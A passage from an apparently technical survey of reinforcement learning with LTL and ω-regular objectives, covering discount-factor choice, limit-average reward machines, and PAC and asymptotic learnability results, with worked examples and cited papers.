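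As q falls to zero, the critical factor approaches 1. But at q = 0, every γ is correct, because a2 is worth nothing and a1 is the right choice. So a learner that has never seen the agent leave the waiting state can't tell whether every γ is correct or only those extremely close to 1.

### Choosing the parameters from partial knowledge

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, object that earlier methods come with proofs that good parameters exist but leave it unclear how to choose them, even with some knowledge of the environment. Their scheme generalises the one by Bozkurt and colleagues. A counter records how many accepting steps the agent has taken, up to a limit K. An accepting step gives a reward R of at most U, which can depend on the counter, and has the discount factor 1 − R. Every other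 step gives no reward and has the discount factor γ. With K = 0 and a reward of U, this is Bozkurt and colleagues' rule with γ_B = 1 − U. With a larger K, the designer can make the reward for the first few accepting steps small, so that the agent doesn't settle for early accepting steps that are easy to reach but don't lead to more.

They also give explicit formulas for the two parameters:

U = 1/c and γ = 1 − 1/(cn + d),

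where c is the expected number of accepting steps on runs that eventually fail, d is the expected number of other steps before a successful run reaches the part of the environment where it can succeed forever, and n is the expected number of steps between accepting steps from then on. In one of their test environments, a small grid with a random gate, c and d are about 10 and n is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95.

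In experiments on this grid, their algorithm learned the optimal policy with U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. It still did when they raised γ to 0.995 or lowered U to 0.01, but failed when they lowered γ to 0.9 or raised U to 0.5. So a wide range of values works when success takes about ten steps, but we can infer little from this about environments where it takes thousands.

The formulas assume that the best policy has a much higher satisfaction probability than the next best, and Shao and Kwiatkowska mention a gap of about 0.5. In the four-state environment with q = 0.1, d is 11 and n is 1. No failing run takes an accepting step, so c can be set to 1, and the formula gives γ ≈ 0.92. This is high enough for p1 = 0.5, where the critical factor is 0.909, but not for p1 = 0.9, where it is 0.989.

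For designers who don't know c, d and n, Shao and Kwiatkowska suggest using |S|/p_min as an upper bound on c and d, and |S| as an upper bound on n, where |S| is the number of states and p_min is the smallest non-zero transition probability. Shao's later thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, repeats these bounds. They are too low for some environments. For example, an agent on a ladder with 20 rungs might climb one rung with probability 1/2 at each step and otherwise fall back to the bottom. It is certain to reach the goal at the top eventually, but it needs 20 successful steps in a row, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average. With a start state, the goal and a dead end, the environment has 23 states, so |S|/p_min is only 46.

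The error leads to a wrong policy. With these bounds the formula gives γ ≈ 0.9991, at which the ladder has a discounted value of about 0.0005. The agent will therefore prefer an action that reaches the goal immediately with probability 1/2 and otherwise hits the dead end, even though the ladder always succeeds and the gap in success probability is exactly 0.5. In general, the average time until a memoryless policy enters a part of the environment that it never leaves is at most |S|/p_min^|S|, a bound of about 190 million steps here. The proof that suitable values of U and γ exist is unaffected because it doesn't rely on the lower bounds.

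Even with a correct lower bound on the transition probabilities, a fixed γ is only approximately right (see the section on reachability). Suppose the wait after a2 ends with probability q = 0.1 at each step, then leads to the goal with probability r and otherwise to a dead end. At γ = 0.99, a2 is worth about 0.908r, so discounting makes an immediate 50 percent chance of success worth more than a delayed chance of up to about 55 percent. Raising γ to 0.9999 reduces the largest possible loss from about five percentage points to about 0.05, but some loss remains possible for any γ below 1.

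### The cost of a discount factor close to 1

In practice, people choose a value close to 1 and hope it is above the threshold. Alur and colleagues describe a large default value of λ as the usual heuristic for the random exit. The same condition appears in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020), which shows that its method can learn an optimal policy when the discount factor is "sufficiently close to one". The method is for formulas with several accepting sets, and rewards the agent for returning to a set it hasn't visited for some time.

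The guarantee still holds with a larger γ, but learning is slower. For p1 = 0.9, reducing q from 0.1 to 0.001 moves the critical factor about a hundred times closer to 1. The Q-learning sample bound from the first section contains 1/(1 − γ)⁴, so it grows by a factor of about a hundred million. A designer who picks a very large γ as a precaution faces this larger bound even if the environment turns out to be fast.

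The problem with multiple solutions also returns in a milder form. With γ below 1, Q-learning can correct an inflated estimate for "stay", but each update lowers it only by a fraction equal to the learning rate times (1 − γ). At γ = 0.9999999 and a learning rate of 0.1, it takes about 69 million updates to lower the estimate from 1 to 1/2. During that time, the agent behaves much as it would without discounting.

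Finally, rounding can push γ to the wrong side of the threshold. For p1 = 0.9 and q = 10⁻⁶, the critical factor is about 0.99999989, so γ = 0.9999999 is large enough. But neural-network software commonly uses 32-bit numbers, and the nearest one to this γ is about 0.99999988, which is too small. For p1 = 0.99, γ would have to exceed 0.99999998, but 0.99999999 rounds to exactly 1 in this format, which removes the discounting and with it the guarantee of a unique solution.

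## Does averaging the reward instead of discounting it solve the problem?

Averaging solves the translation problem but not the learning problem. Every LTL formula has a reward machine for which maximizing the limit-average reward gives the right policies under all dynamics P. In general, this machine has to read the environment's states and actions and needs a lot of memory. Learning from it is hard because a tiny change in P can change the limit-average reward as abruptly as it changes the probability of satisfying the formula.

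### Reachability, safety and other obligations

Alur and colleagues translate F goal with a two-state machine. It starts in "not yet", where every step gives a reward of 0. When it reads the label "goal", it moves permanently to "reached", where every step gives a reward of 1. If a run first reaches the goal at step k, its average reward after t steps is about (t − k)/t, which tends to 1 however large k is. A run that never reaches the goal averages 0. The limit-average reward of a policy therefore equals its satisfaction probability, whatever P is. For G safe, the machine gives a reward of 1 until the first unsafe state and 0 from then on.

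In the four-state environment for F goal, the average reward for a2 is 1 for every positive q and 0 at q = 0. It jumps at q = 0, as the satisfaction probability does, which no discounted reward can do. In the safety example, the safe steps before the accident determined the agent's choice at γ = 0.99, but they contribute nothing to the long-run average. The average reward is 0 for a2 and 1/2 for a1, so the agent correctly chooses a1.

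A finite delay in reaching the goal also changes neither the average reward nor whether the formula is satisfied, so an agent that idles for a million steps before walking to the goal is optimal for both.

The same method works for the whole obligation class, which consists of logical combinations of guarantee and safety formulas. For the task of stopping at a petrol station exactly once, the machine gives a reward of 1 per step only while the visit count is one. In general, an obligation formula has a deterministic automaton that can be divided into strongly connected parts, which are sets of states that can all reach one another. Whether a run satisfies the formula depends only on the part where it ends up, so the machine gives a reward of 1 per step in the accepting parts and 0 elsewhere.

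### Machines that read only labels

These machines all read only labels, so the designer can build them from the formula without knowing the environment's states. But Alur and colleagues prove that this is impossible for G F gate, the task of returning to a gate infinitely often.

The patrol robot from the previous section chooses between an even chance of staying at the gate forever (a1) and a certain visit at every tenth step (a2). If the machine gives a reward of 1 for each step at the gate, a1 averages 0.5 and a2 only 0.1, so the robot makes the wrong choice. A machine with more memory could give 1 for every step within 20 steps of the last visit, which would raise a2's average to 1. But if a2 led to a visit only at every thousandth step, it would average about 0.02, and the robot would again choose a1.

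The proof shows that every finite machine has this weakness. While the machine reads only "no gate", it must eventually enter a cycle. The average reward on any such cycle must be lower than on any cycle where it reads only "gate", because otherwise the machine would fail in an environment where the agent simply chooses between staying at the gate and staying away. Since the machine has finitely many cycles, there is a fixed gap ε between the "gate" averages and the "no gate" averages. If the robot keeps visiting the gate forever but with long enough pauses, its average reward is within ε/2 of that of a "no gate" cycle. An action that leads to a permanent stay at the gate with probability slightly below 1 then has a higher expected average reward, although the rare visits are certain to satisfy the task.

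This argument extends to every formula outside the obligation class. There seems to be no published statement of this, so here is the proof. Run the formula's automaton and the reward machine side by side. If the formula isn't an obligation, some strongly connected part of the combined automaton contains both an accepting and a rejecting cycle. One can therefore find a cycle y and a longer cycle z, which starts at the same point and passes through the whole part, such that

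- repeating y forever has one outcome, and
- repeating "m rounds of y, then z" forever has the opposite outcome, for every m.

Suppose that y alone violates the formula, and let r be its average reward and r_m that of the mixture. A correct machine must give r_m > r for every m, but r_m tends to r as m grows. Let action a1 lead to the mixture with m = 1 or to y alone, each with probability 1/2, so that its expected average reward is (r_1 + r)/2. Let a2 lead to the mixture with m large enough that r_m < (r_1 + r)/2. The agent then chooses a1, which satisfies the formula with probability 1/2, over a2, which always satisfies it. If y alone satisfies the formula and the mixture violates it, the inequalities reverse, and the agent prefers certain failure to an even chance of success.

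Label-only machines with limit-average reward can translate the obligation formulas and no others. This class is much larger than the finitary formulas, the only ones discounted reward can translate, but it excludes patrol tasks, such as returning to a gate infinitely often (G F gate), and tasks that require eventually staying in some condition forever, such as upright (F G upright).

### Rewards without memory

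Even a designer who knows the environment's states cannot always translate a task into an ordinary reward function, which may depend on the state, the action and the next state but not on the history. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* shows this for the task "visit the petrol station exactly once" in a deterministic environment with two states.

The car starts on the road, s0. Action a keeps it on the road, and action b takes it to the petrol station, s1, from which b leads back to the road. To satisfy the task, the car must stay on the road for some number of steps, visit the station once, return, and then choose a forever. The rewards for the visit don't affect the long-run average, so every such policy averages R(s0, a, s0). A policy that never visits the station has the same average, so it is optimal whenever the policies that satisfy the task are.

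This failure occurs even when the probabilities P are fully known. It also follows from the fact that every memoryless reward has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless. In this environment, such a policy either never visits the station or visits it over and over, and both violate the task. The same argument rules out memoryless discounted rewards.

To check whether memory matters only because the task involves counting, the paper's appendix considers the task of visiting one of two marked states infinitely often. Whether a run satisfies this task never depends on any finite beginning of the run. In the start state, action a leads with probability p1 to the first marked state, where the agent stays, and otherwise to a dead end. Action b keeps the agent in the start state with probability p2 and otherwise sends it through the second marked state and back to the start.

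When p1 = p2 = 1, action a always succeeds and b never does, so the reward for staying in the first marked state must be higher than the reward for staying in the start state. If both probabilities are slightly lower, always choosing b is certain to succeed, because the agent passes through the second marked state again and again. But choosing b still gives only the reward for staying in the start state on nearly every step, so the agent chooses a, which can now fail.

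In this second example, a memoryless reward would be enough if the designer knew which transitions are possible (the support). When p1 and p2 are both known to lie strictly between 0 and 1, the reward can give 1 for each step on the b route and for each step in the first marked state. So a general translation needs some of its memory only to make up for not knowing the support.

### A reward machine for every formula when the support is known

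In their Open Problem 1, Alur and colleagues asked whether every LTL formula has an optimality-preserving translation into limit-average reward if the machine may also read states and actions. The 2024 paper proves that every formula does. The result also covers all ω-regular tasks, which are those that a finite automaton on infinite runs can recognise. These include every LTL task and some that LTL cannot express, such as "the light is on at every even step".

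The construction is easiest to follow when the designer knows the support. It starts from the product of the environment with a deterministic Rabin automaton for the formula. Here the automaton's green and red sets contain states instead of transitions.

An end component of the product is a set of states and actions within which the agent can stay forever and can get from any state to any other. Under any policy, the states and actions that occur infinitely often in a run form an end component with probability 1. An end component is accepting if, for some pair, it contains a green state and no red state. A run that satisfies the formula therefore ends up, with probability 1, in an accepting end component. The support alone determines which sets are accepting end components.

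Giving a reward of 1 for every step in an accepting end component can give the maximum average reward to a policy that fails the task. Suppose that a robot in a yard can either rest or try to get to the gate, which works with probability q at each step, and that it always returns from the gate to the yard. For the task G F gate, the whole environment is one accepting end component, so a robot that rests in the yard forever would receive a reward of 1 at every step without ever going to the gate.

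The paper avoids this by using accepting *simple* end components, which contain exactly one action for each state. The example has only one such component, with "try" in the yard and "return" at the gate. An agent that takes only the component's actions has no choices left, so it visits every state of the component infinitely often with probability 1 and satisfies the formula.

Every accepting end component contains a simple one. If a state has more than one action, there is a path from it to a green state that doesn't pass through the starting state again. We can keep the first action on this path, delete one of the state's other actions, and remove all states that the agent can no longer reach. This leaves a smaller accepting end component, and repeating the step eventually leaves one action per state.

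The designer then makes a numbered list of simple components that covers every state belonging to any of them. If a state is in several components on the list, the one with the lowest number determines the prescribed action. The reward machine tracks the state of the Rabin automaton and works as follows:

- Outside the listed components, each step pays 0.
- Inside them, each step pays 1.
- If the agent is inside a listed component and takes an action other than the prescribed one, the machine moves to a sink and pays 0 forever after.

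Each run has an average of 0 or 1. An agent that follows the prescribed actions may move from one component to another with a lower number, but this can happen only finitely often, so it eventually stays in a single component. A run with average 1 therefore satisfies the formula with probability 1. Writing J_R(π) for the limit-average reward of a policy π and J_φ(π) for its satisfaction probability, this gives

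J_R(π) ≤ J_φ(π) for every policy π.

The reward may underrate a policy. A robot that rests once and then tries forever satisfies G F gate, but the machine pays it nothing in the long run. However, any policy π can be changed into a policy π′ that copies π until it enters a listed component and follows the prescribed actions from then on. Since every run that satisfies the formula enters such a component with probability 1,

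J_φ(π) ≤ J_R(π′).

The two inequalities imply that the highest possible reward equals the highest satisfaction probability. Together with the first inequality, this means that any policy within ε of the highest reward is also within ε of the highest satisfaction probability. When ε = 0, every policy that is optimal for the reward is optimal for the formula.

The machine avoids the problem of rare visits because it rewards attempts rather than visits. The robot in the yard receives 1 for every attempt, successful or not, so its average reward is 1 for every positive q, even if it reaches the gate only once in a million steps. A machine that reads only labels can't do this because the labels don't show whether the robot is trying or resting, so the construction doesn't contradict the impossibility result for such machines.

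If the support is known, the machine needs only one more state than the Rabin automaton. The paper also gives a variant that can be constructed in time polynomial in the sizes of the environment and the automaton.

### Learning the support along the way

If the support is unknown, the designer doesn't know which sets are end components. The 2024 paper solves this by having the machine record the set E of all product transitions that have occurred so far. At each step, the machine gives reward as if E were the complete support. It also keeps a flag for whether the agent has deviated from the prescribed actions. When a new transition occurs, the machine adds it to E, switches to the list of components for the new E, and clears the flag.

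In the example of the robot in the yard, E is empty at first and the machine gives no reward. Once the robot has reached the gate and returned, E contains a complete round trip, and the machine gives a reward of 1 for each step as long as the robot keeps trying. If q = 0, no round trip occurs and the reward stays at 0.

The machine can give the wrong reward for a while. In the safety example, the waiting state looks like an accepting component until the agent first falls into the danger zone, so the machine gives a reward of 1 per step. After that fall, E grows and the reward drops to 0 permanently.

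Such errors don't matter in the end. There are only finitely many possible transitions, so E eventually stops growing. If the agent takes the same actions infinitely often, every transition that has a positive probability under these actions eventually occurs, with probability 1. A component that still looks closed after infinitely many steps is therefore closed. The agent receives mistaken rewards for only finitely many steps, so they don't affect the long-run average. A discounted reward would count them in full because they come early.

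Both inequalities therefore hold for every P, and the machine depends only on the states, actions, labels and formula, so the translation is optimality-preserving.

The machine may need a lot of memory. An environment with four states and two actions and an automaton with two states allow 4 · 2 · 2 · 4 = 64 product transitions. There are 2⁶⁴ possible sets E, so the machine may have more than 10¹⁹ states. A single run meets at most 65 of these sets, because E only grows, and a program can create the machine's states only when a run reaches them. But a learner that relies on many runs must learn separate values for each set it encounters. The paper conjectures that the small machine for a known support is as small as possible, but doesn't show whether the exponential growth is necessary when the support is unknown.

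The translation also settles the limit-average half of Open Problem 2, which was to find a step-wise reduction that preserves optimality. Combining the translation with the product of the environment and the reward machine gives such a reduction from every LTL formula to a plain limit-average reward. This reduction is also robust in the sense of Alur and colleagues, with ε′ = ε.

### An earlier translation for agents that never reset

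Two years earlier, in *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Kazemi, Perez and colleagues gave a much smaller reward machine for a narrower class of tasks and environments. They wanted an agent to learn in a single continuous run, without being reset to the initial state. They therefore assumed that the environment is *communicating*, meaning that the agent can reach every state from every other, so it can recover from any mistake.

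The tasks are absolute liveness properties. If a run satisfies such a property, adding any finite sequence of steps to its start gives a run that also satisfies it. F goal, G F gate and F G upright are examples, but G safe isn't, because a single unsafe step at the start would violate it. In a communicating environment, the highest achievable probability of satisfying such a task is always 0 or 1.

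The reward machine follows a Büchi automaton for the task and gives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition. The agent can also reset the automaton to its starting state at any time, for a negative reward c. The agent needs this option because the automaton can get stuck even when the environment can't. For example, in the task F G a ∨ F G ¬a, the agent has to guess whether a will stay true forever or stay false forever, and without a reset it could never revise its guess.

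Rewarding each accepting transition made the patrol robot wrongly prefer an even chance of frequent visits. It does less harm here because, if any policy can succeed, some policy succeeds with certainty from every state, so the agent never has to weigh the frequency of visits against the probability of success.

However, the penalty c must be large enough, and how large depends on P. Suppose a robot should eventually stay on site forever and keep returning to the gate (F G site ∧ G F gate). On a sheltered route, it passes the gate every tenth step, for an average reward of 0.1. It could also stand at the gate, but there the wind blows it off the site with probability 0.001 at each step, after which it walks back and resets the automaton. This second policy is certain to violate the task, but its average reward is roughly 1 + c/1000. The robot takes the sheltered route only if c is below about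 −900. If the probability of being blown off were a thousand times smaller, c would have to be below about −900,000. The general bound in the proof is −1/p_min, where p_min is a lower bound on how often resets occur under the policies that keep making them. Kazemi and colleagues guarantee convergence only "for a suitable value of c".

The guarantee also covers only policies that are memoryless in the product. For F G a, an agent with memory could see a once and reset, see it twice and reset, then three times, and so on. The resets become so rare that its average reward is the same as if it stayed at a forever, but they never stop, so it violates the task. The sink in the 2024 construction excludes such policies, because after E has stopped growing, a single deviation ends all further reward.

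Kazemi and colleagues tried 200 random parameter settings for each method on each of ten benchmarks, without resetting the environment. On many benchmarks, neither the discounted method of Hahn and colleagues nor that of Bozkurt and colleagues succeeded with any setting, while the average-reward method succeeded with some settings on all ten. When the discounted methods could reset the environment, all three methods learned optimal policies. In this comparison, a penalty of −1 was enough for eight benchmarks, but one needed tuning to −150.

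In March 2026, Kazemi and colleagues published a longer journal version that extends the method to environments that also contain states the agent eventually leaves for good under any policy. In these environments, the method only handles tasks like G F gate, where adding or removing finitely many steps at the start of a run doesn't change whether the run satisfies the task. The new version also lets the agent pursue an ordinary average reward as a second goal, among the policies that satisfy the formula.

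### Average reward is as fragile as the formula

Limit-average values can jump when P changes slightly, which is why the translation works for all formulas, but it also makes these values hard to learn. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with the safety environments M₀ and M_δ, whose transition probabilities differ by at most δ. With the safety machine from the start of this section, always taking a1 earns an average reward of 1 in M₀ and 0 in M_δ, while the best policy for M_δ earns an average of 0 in M₀. A learner could therefore estimate P almost perfectly and still compute a policy with the lowest possible average reward.

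Observing the rewards directly doesn't help either. If δ is tiny, an agent that keeps taking a1 in M_δ will probably see only rewards of 1 for a very long time, just as it would in M₀. The average over any finite number of steps may be far from the long-run average, and the observed rewards don't show how far.

The standard algorithms for average reward therefore need assumptions about the environment. Differential Q-learning, which Kazemi and colleagues use, keeps an estimate r̄ of the best achievable average and moves each table entry q(s, a) towards

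r − r̄ + max over a′ of q(s′, a′).

Average reward has no discount factor below 1 to shrink the errors, and the proof of convergence requires, among other things, a communicating environment. The products in the 2024 translation generally don't meet this condition. For example, after a second visit to the petrol station, the machine can never return to "one visit", and no later behaviour can repair the mistake.

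The 2024 paper therefore couldn't rely on an existing algorithm with a convergence proof, and introduces its own learning method, which solves a series of discounted problems. The method becomes optimal in the limit, but Palasamudram and colleagues point out that it has no implementation and that its analysis doesn't indicate when the policies become optimal.

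## What can a learner be guaranteed when the probabilities are unknown?

Changing the reward would not remove the difficulty, which comes from the task itself. For any LTL formula that isn't finitary, no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples that can be computed in advance. Such a guarantee becomes possible if the learner is also told roughly how slow or rare the important events are. Without that information, a learner can still be guaranteed to reach optimal policies eventually, but not within any particular number of samples.

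### What a PAC guarantee requires

The user of a PAC algorithm chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm outputs a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. Yang and colleagues require N to be polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, |S| and |A|. Alur and colleagues consider algorithms that output a new policy after every sample, and require that at most N of the policies output over an infinite run are more than ε below the optimum. Their N can be any function of the same quantities and the size of the formula. In both definitions, N must not depend on P.

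Discounted reward can meet this requirement because, unlike the satisfaction probability, it hardly depends on transitions that are too rare to appear in the samples.

### Two environments that look the same

Yang and colleagues use two environments, each with three states, g, h and q. The agent starts in g and can never leave h or q. In the first environment, action a1 leads from g to h with probability p, and action a2 leads from g to q with probability p. In the second, the effects of a1 and a2 are swapped. If the agent stays in g, it can choose again. The task is F h (eventually reach h), so an agent that always takes the action that can lead to h succeeds with probability 1, and one that always takes the other action never succeeds.

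In both environments, the agent leaves g with probability p at each step, whatever it does. Let x be the probability that it is taking a1 when it leaves. The history looks the same in both environments until then, so a given policy has the same x in both. The agent reaches h with probability x in the first environment and 1 − x in the second. These can't both exceed 1/2, so no policy is within ε of optimal in both environments when ε is below 1/2.

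Now suppose that the learner has drawn N samples and has never seen a transition out of g. The probability of this is at least (1 − p)^N, and such samples don't show which of the two environments the learner is in. Its chance of outputting a good policy for the first environment and its chance of outputting a good one for the second add up to at most 1, so in one of the two it fails at least half the time. Its total failure probability there is at least (1 − p)^N/2. A PAC guarantee needs this to be at most δ, which for δ below 1/2 means

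N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the bound is 16 samples at p = 0.1, about 1,600 at p = 0.001 and 1.6 million at p = 10⁻⁶. The environments have three states and two actions for every p, so no number of samples that depends only on |S|, |A|, ε and δ is enough for all of them. The bound holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

Yang and colleagues use uncommittable words to label the states of similar pairs so that the same bound applies to every formula that isn't finitary. For finitary formulas, they use an existing PAC algorithm for rewards over a fixed number of steps. A learner loses very little by overlooking a rare transition in this case, because a transition with probability 10⁻⁶ at each step has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring within 100 steps. An LTL formula is therefore PAC-learnable if and only if it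 is finitary.

### The proof for safety

Alur and colleagues independently proved in 2021 that safety tasks have no PAC algorithm. In both of their environments, the agent can stay at home or move to a refuge, which it can leave only by falling into a danger zone. In the first environment, home is perfectly safe, but each step in the refuge leads to the danger zone with probability p. In the second, the refuge is perfectly safe, and each step at home carries that risk instead. A policy within ε < 1/2 of optimal in the first environment must stay at home forever with probability above 1/2. In the second environment, the same policy falls into the danger zone with probability above 1/2, so again no policy is near-optimal in both.

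Their definition allows N bad policies to occur at any time, so the rest of the proof relies on counting policies. Suppose an algorithm guarantees at most N bad policies with probability 0.9. Choose p so small that, with probability at least 0.9, none of the first 2N + 1 samples shows the danger zone. For N = 1 million, p = 5 × 10⁻⁸ is small enough. Then, in each environment, the probability is at least 0.8 that both none of these samples shows the danger zone and most of the first 2N + 1 policies are good.

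In a third environment, both home and the refuge are perfectly safe, so an algorithm running there never sees danger in its samples. With probability at least 0.8, most of its first 2N + 1 policies are therefore good for the first environment, and with probability at least 0.8, most are good for the second. No policy is good for both, so these two events cannot happen together and their probabilities cannot sum to more than 1. But they sum to at least 1.6, so no algorithm can keep the promise.

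Alur and colleagues add that, with small changes, the proof also works for reachability. They also show that limit-average reward has no PAC algorithm either, since it can express safety.

Knowing the support would be enough to find the right action in these pairs, but it is not enough in general. In a slightly modified version of Yang and colleagues' pair, the right action leads to h in 90 percent of exits and to q in 10 percent, and the wrong action does the reverse. Both environments now have the same support, and the best satisfaction probability is 0.9. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two environments still add up to 1, so for ε below 0.4 no policy is good in both, and the same lower bound on N follows.

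Alur and colleagues describe a 2014 algorithm by Fu and Topcu as a PAC algorithm for learners that know the support. According to Yang and colleagues, its guarantee also depends on how long the environment takes to reach a steady state.

### How existing algorithms behave

Yang and colleagues also tested whether published algorithms need more samples when p is small. They ran the methods of Sadigh, Hahn, Bozkurt and their respective colleagues on the task F h in the environments above, and on a second task adapted from a case study by Sadigh and colleagues. For F h, they used five values of p between 0.1 and 0.001 and 21 sample sizes between 10 and 100,000. They repeated each of the 105 combinations until they could estimate, with a standard deviation of at most 0.01, how often the algorithm produced a policy within 0.1 of optimal.

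With the Q-learning version of Bozkurt and colleagues' method, this success rate rose from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew. For smaller p, the rise came later, and Yang and colleagues describe the number of samples needed for a 90 percent success rate as growing exponentially. The lower bound requires growth only in proportion to 1/p. The other algorithms and the second task gave similar results. These experiments can't prove that no better algorithm exists, but they show that a user who doesn't know p can't tell which curve applies or how far to trust a policy after, say, 10,000 samples.

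### Translating and learning are different problems

The finitary formulas are the only ones with a discounted translation and the only ones with a PAC algorithm, but neither theorem implies the other. If F goal had a correct discounted reward, a PAC algorithm could find a policy that is nearly optimal for that reward. But how close to optimal the policy must be for that reward to be nearly optimal for F goal could depend on P, and then the number of samples needed would too. Alur and colleagues give the same reason why their theorem on robust reductions doesn't follow from their theorem on PAC learning.

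The lack of a translation rules out only learners that maximise one fixed discounted reward. A learner could still directly estimate the probability of reaching the goal.

The difference becomes visible when the learner has some knowledge of P. For F goal, the results are:

| What the learner knows about P | Correct discounted reward | Correct reduction to discounted reward | PAC guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
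| nothing | no | no | no |
| the support | no | yes | no |
| the support and a positive lower bound on its probabilities | no | yes | yes |

In the second row, the reduction multiplies all values by an unknown factor that can be extremely small, so the learner can't know how precisely it has to solve the discounted problem. In the third row, a PAC algorithm exists even though no single discounted reward is correct for all the remaining environments.

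### Knowing the smallest probability

Let p_min be a positive lower bound on all non-zero transition probabilities. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, use such a bound to learn reachability tasks. Their algorithm keeps a lower bound L(s) and an upper bound U(s) on the best probability of reaching the goal from each state s. At first, L is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and U is 1 everywhere. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

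1. It simulates a run, choosing actions that look best according to the current bounds, until the run reaches the goal or seems to be stuck in an end component.
2. It counts the observed transitions and updates the bounds along the run.
3. It looks for end components without a goal state and lowers their upper bounds to the value of the best way out.

It stops when U and L in the initial state are less than ε apart.

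Palasamudram and colleagues, who reuse the update rule, write it as follows. If the learner has taken action a in state s n times, it replaces each observed frequency by a cautious estimate P̂, which is the frequency minus a margin of √(ln(2/δ_P)/(2n)), or 0 if this is negative. Here δ_P is the permitted probability of error for one transition. The new bounds are

L(s, a) = Σ P̂(s, a, s′) L(s′),

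U(s, a) = Σ P̂(s, a, s′) U(s′) + (1 − Σ P̂(s, a, s′)).

The lower bound treats the unassigned probability as certain failure, and the upper bound treats it as certain success. If an action has led to the goal 900 times and to a dead end 100 times, and δ_P = 0.01, the margin is about 0.05 and the bounds are 0.85 and 0.95, provided the learner knows the dead end has value 0.

This last condition requires p_min. The dead end leads only to itself, so updating its upper bound leaves the bound at 1. The learner can lower the bound only if it is confident that there is no rare way out to the goal. If every exit has probability at least p_min, the chance of missing one in n samples is at most (1 − p_min)^n. To make this at most 0.1, the learner needs 2,302 samples if p_min = 0.001 and about 2.3 million if p_min = 10⁻⁶. Apart from a factor of 2 inside the logarithm, the expression for this sample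 count is the same as the lower bound of Yang and colleagues.

A 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues already gave a PAC guarantee from p_min. But Ashok and colleagues calculate that it can run for longer than the age of the universe before its first update, even on a system with 12 states. They report that their method often gives reasonably precise results within minutes on realistic benchmarks. The user can stop it at any time and read the current bounds, although these may still be 0 and 1.

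Whether a designer can know p_min depends on the application. Ashok and colleagues consider this knowledge a fairly light assumption. They note that chemists, for example, typically know bounds on reaction rates, and that one can read p_min off a model written in a standard modelling language. A trustworthy bound may be much harder to get for a physical robot with rare faults.

### Knowing how long to wait

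*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a time, called the ε-recurrence time, instead of a probability. Under a fixed policy, a set of states is final if the agent can never leave it and can reach each of its states from every other. The ε-recurrence time of the policy is the smallest T such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run of T steps visits every state of some final set at least twice. After T steps, the behaviour the run has repeated is usually what it will repeat forever. The ε-recurrence time of an environment is the largest such T over all deterministic memoryless policies.

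The ω-PAC algorithm takes T as input and works on the product MDP, so it can handle any LTL formula. It treats a state-action pair as "known" after sampling it k times.

1. It builds a model in which known actions have their observed frequencies and all other actions lead to immediate success.
2. It computes the best policy for this model and follows it for T steps from the initial state.
3. It updates the counts and repeats, until every action that matters within T steps is known.

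The agent explores because its model overstates the chance of success after an unknown action. If the policy uses only known actions, the model's estimate of its chance of success is accurate. Otherwise, the agent soon tries an unknown action. If k is of the order of |S|²T²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, the final policy is within 6ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the current policy is more than 9ε below the optimum for a number of steps at most of the order of |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴.

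Perez and colleagues tested ω-PAC on a small grid with a trap, where the agent should visit two places repeatedly. The product has 12 states and 4 actions, and T is 19. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula for k gives about 71 million samples per state-action pair, and the program took about 40 minutes. They observed no suboptimal policies, which suggests k was larger than necessary. On a second example, a chain of eight states, much smaller values of k were usually enough.

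If T is unknown but p_min is known, they give the bound

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|).

This bound can be far too cautious. In the grid, the smallest transition probability is 0.2, and the bound is about 22 billion steps instead of 19 steps. A good estimate of the recurrence time therefore helps this algorithm much more than a good value of p_min.

Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee gave a PAC result in 2024 for a third parameter, the expected conditional distance, which is the average number of steps to the goal on runs that reach it. This parameter helps because it gives the learner a deadline. If some optimal policy takes D steps on average when it succeeds, at most a fraction ε of its successful runs take longer than D/ε steps. The best probability of reaching the goal within D/ε steps is therefore within ε of the best probability of reaching it at all (F goal). The task with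 the deadline is finitary, so a learner can master it with a PAC guarantee. In the pair of Yang and colleagues, D is 1/p, so a deadline of 10,000 steps is enough for p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1.

### Guarantees without a date

An asymptotic guarantee only requires that, with probability 1, the satisfaction probabilities of the learner's policies approach the best possible value as the number of samples goes to infinity. The time at which the policies become good may depend on P, whereas a PAC guarantee requires one number of samples that is enough for every P. Yang and colleagues' pair doesn't rule out an asymptotic guarantee, because for any fixed positive p the learner will eventually see an exit from g.

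Low regret is another long-run guarantee. It means that the total shortfall over all episodes grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Majumdar and colleagues gave an algorithm with this guarantee for LTL in 2025. Palasamudram and colleagues point out that low regret allows infinitely many suboptimal policies. For example, a learner that fails completely in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on fails 1,000 times in the first million episodes. Its average shortfall goes to zero, but it never stops failing. But a regret bound does limit the losses during learning, which an asymptotic guarantee doesn't.

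Alur and colleagues asked in their Open Problem 4 whether any algorithm has an asymptotic guarantee for all LTL formulas. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* answered yes in 2024. The method first translates the formula into a limit-average reward machine, as the previous section described, and forms the product with the environment. In round k = 1, 2, 3, …, it then runs a PAC algorithm for discounted reward with

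γ_k = 1 − 1/k, tolerance ε_k = 1/k, failure probability δ_k = 1/k²,

and outputs the resulting policy.

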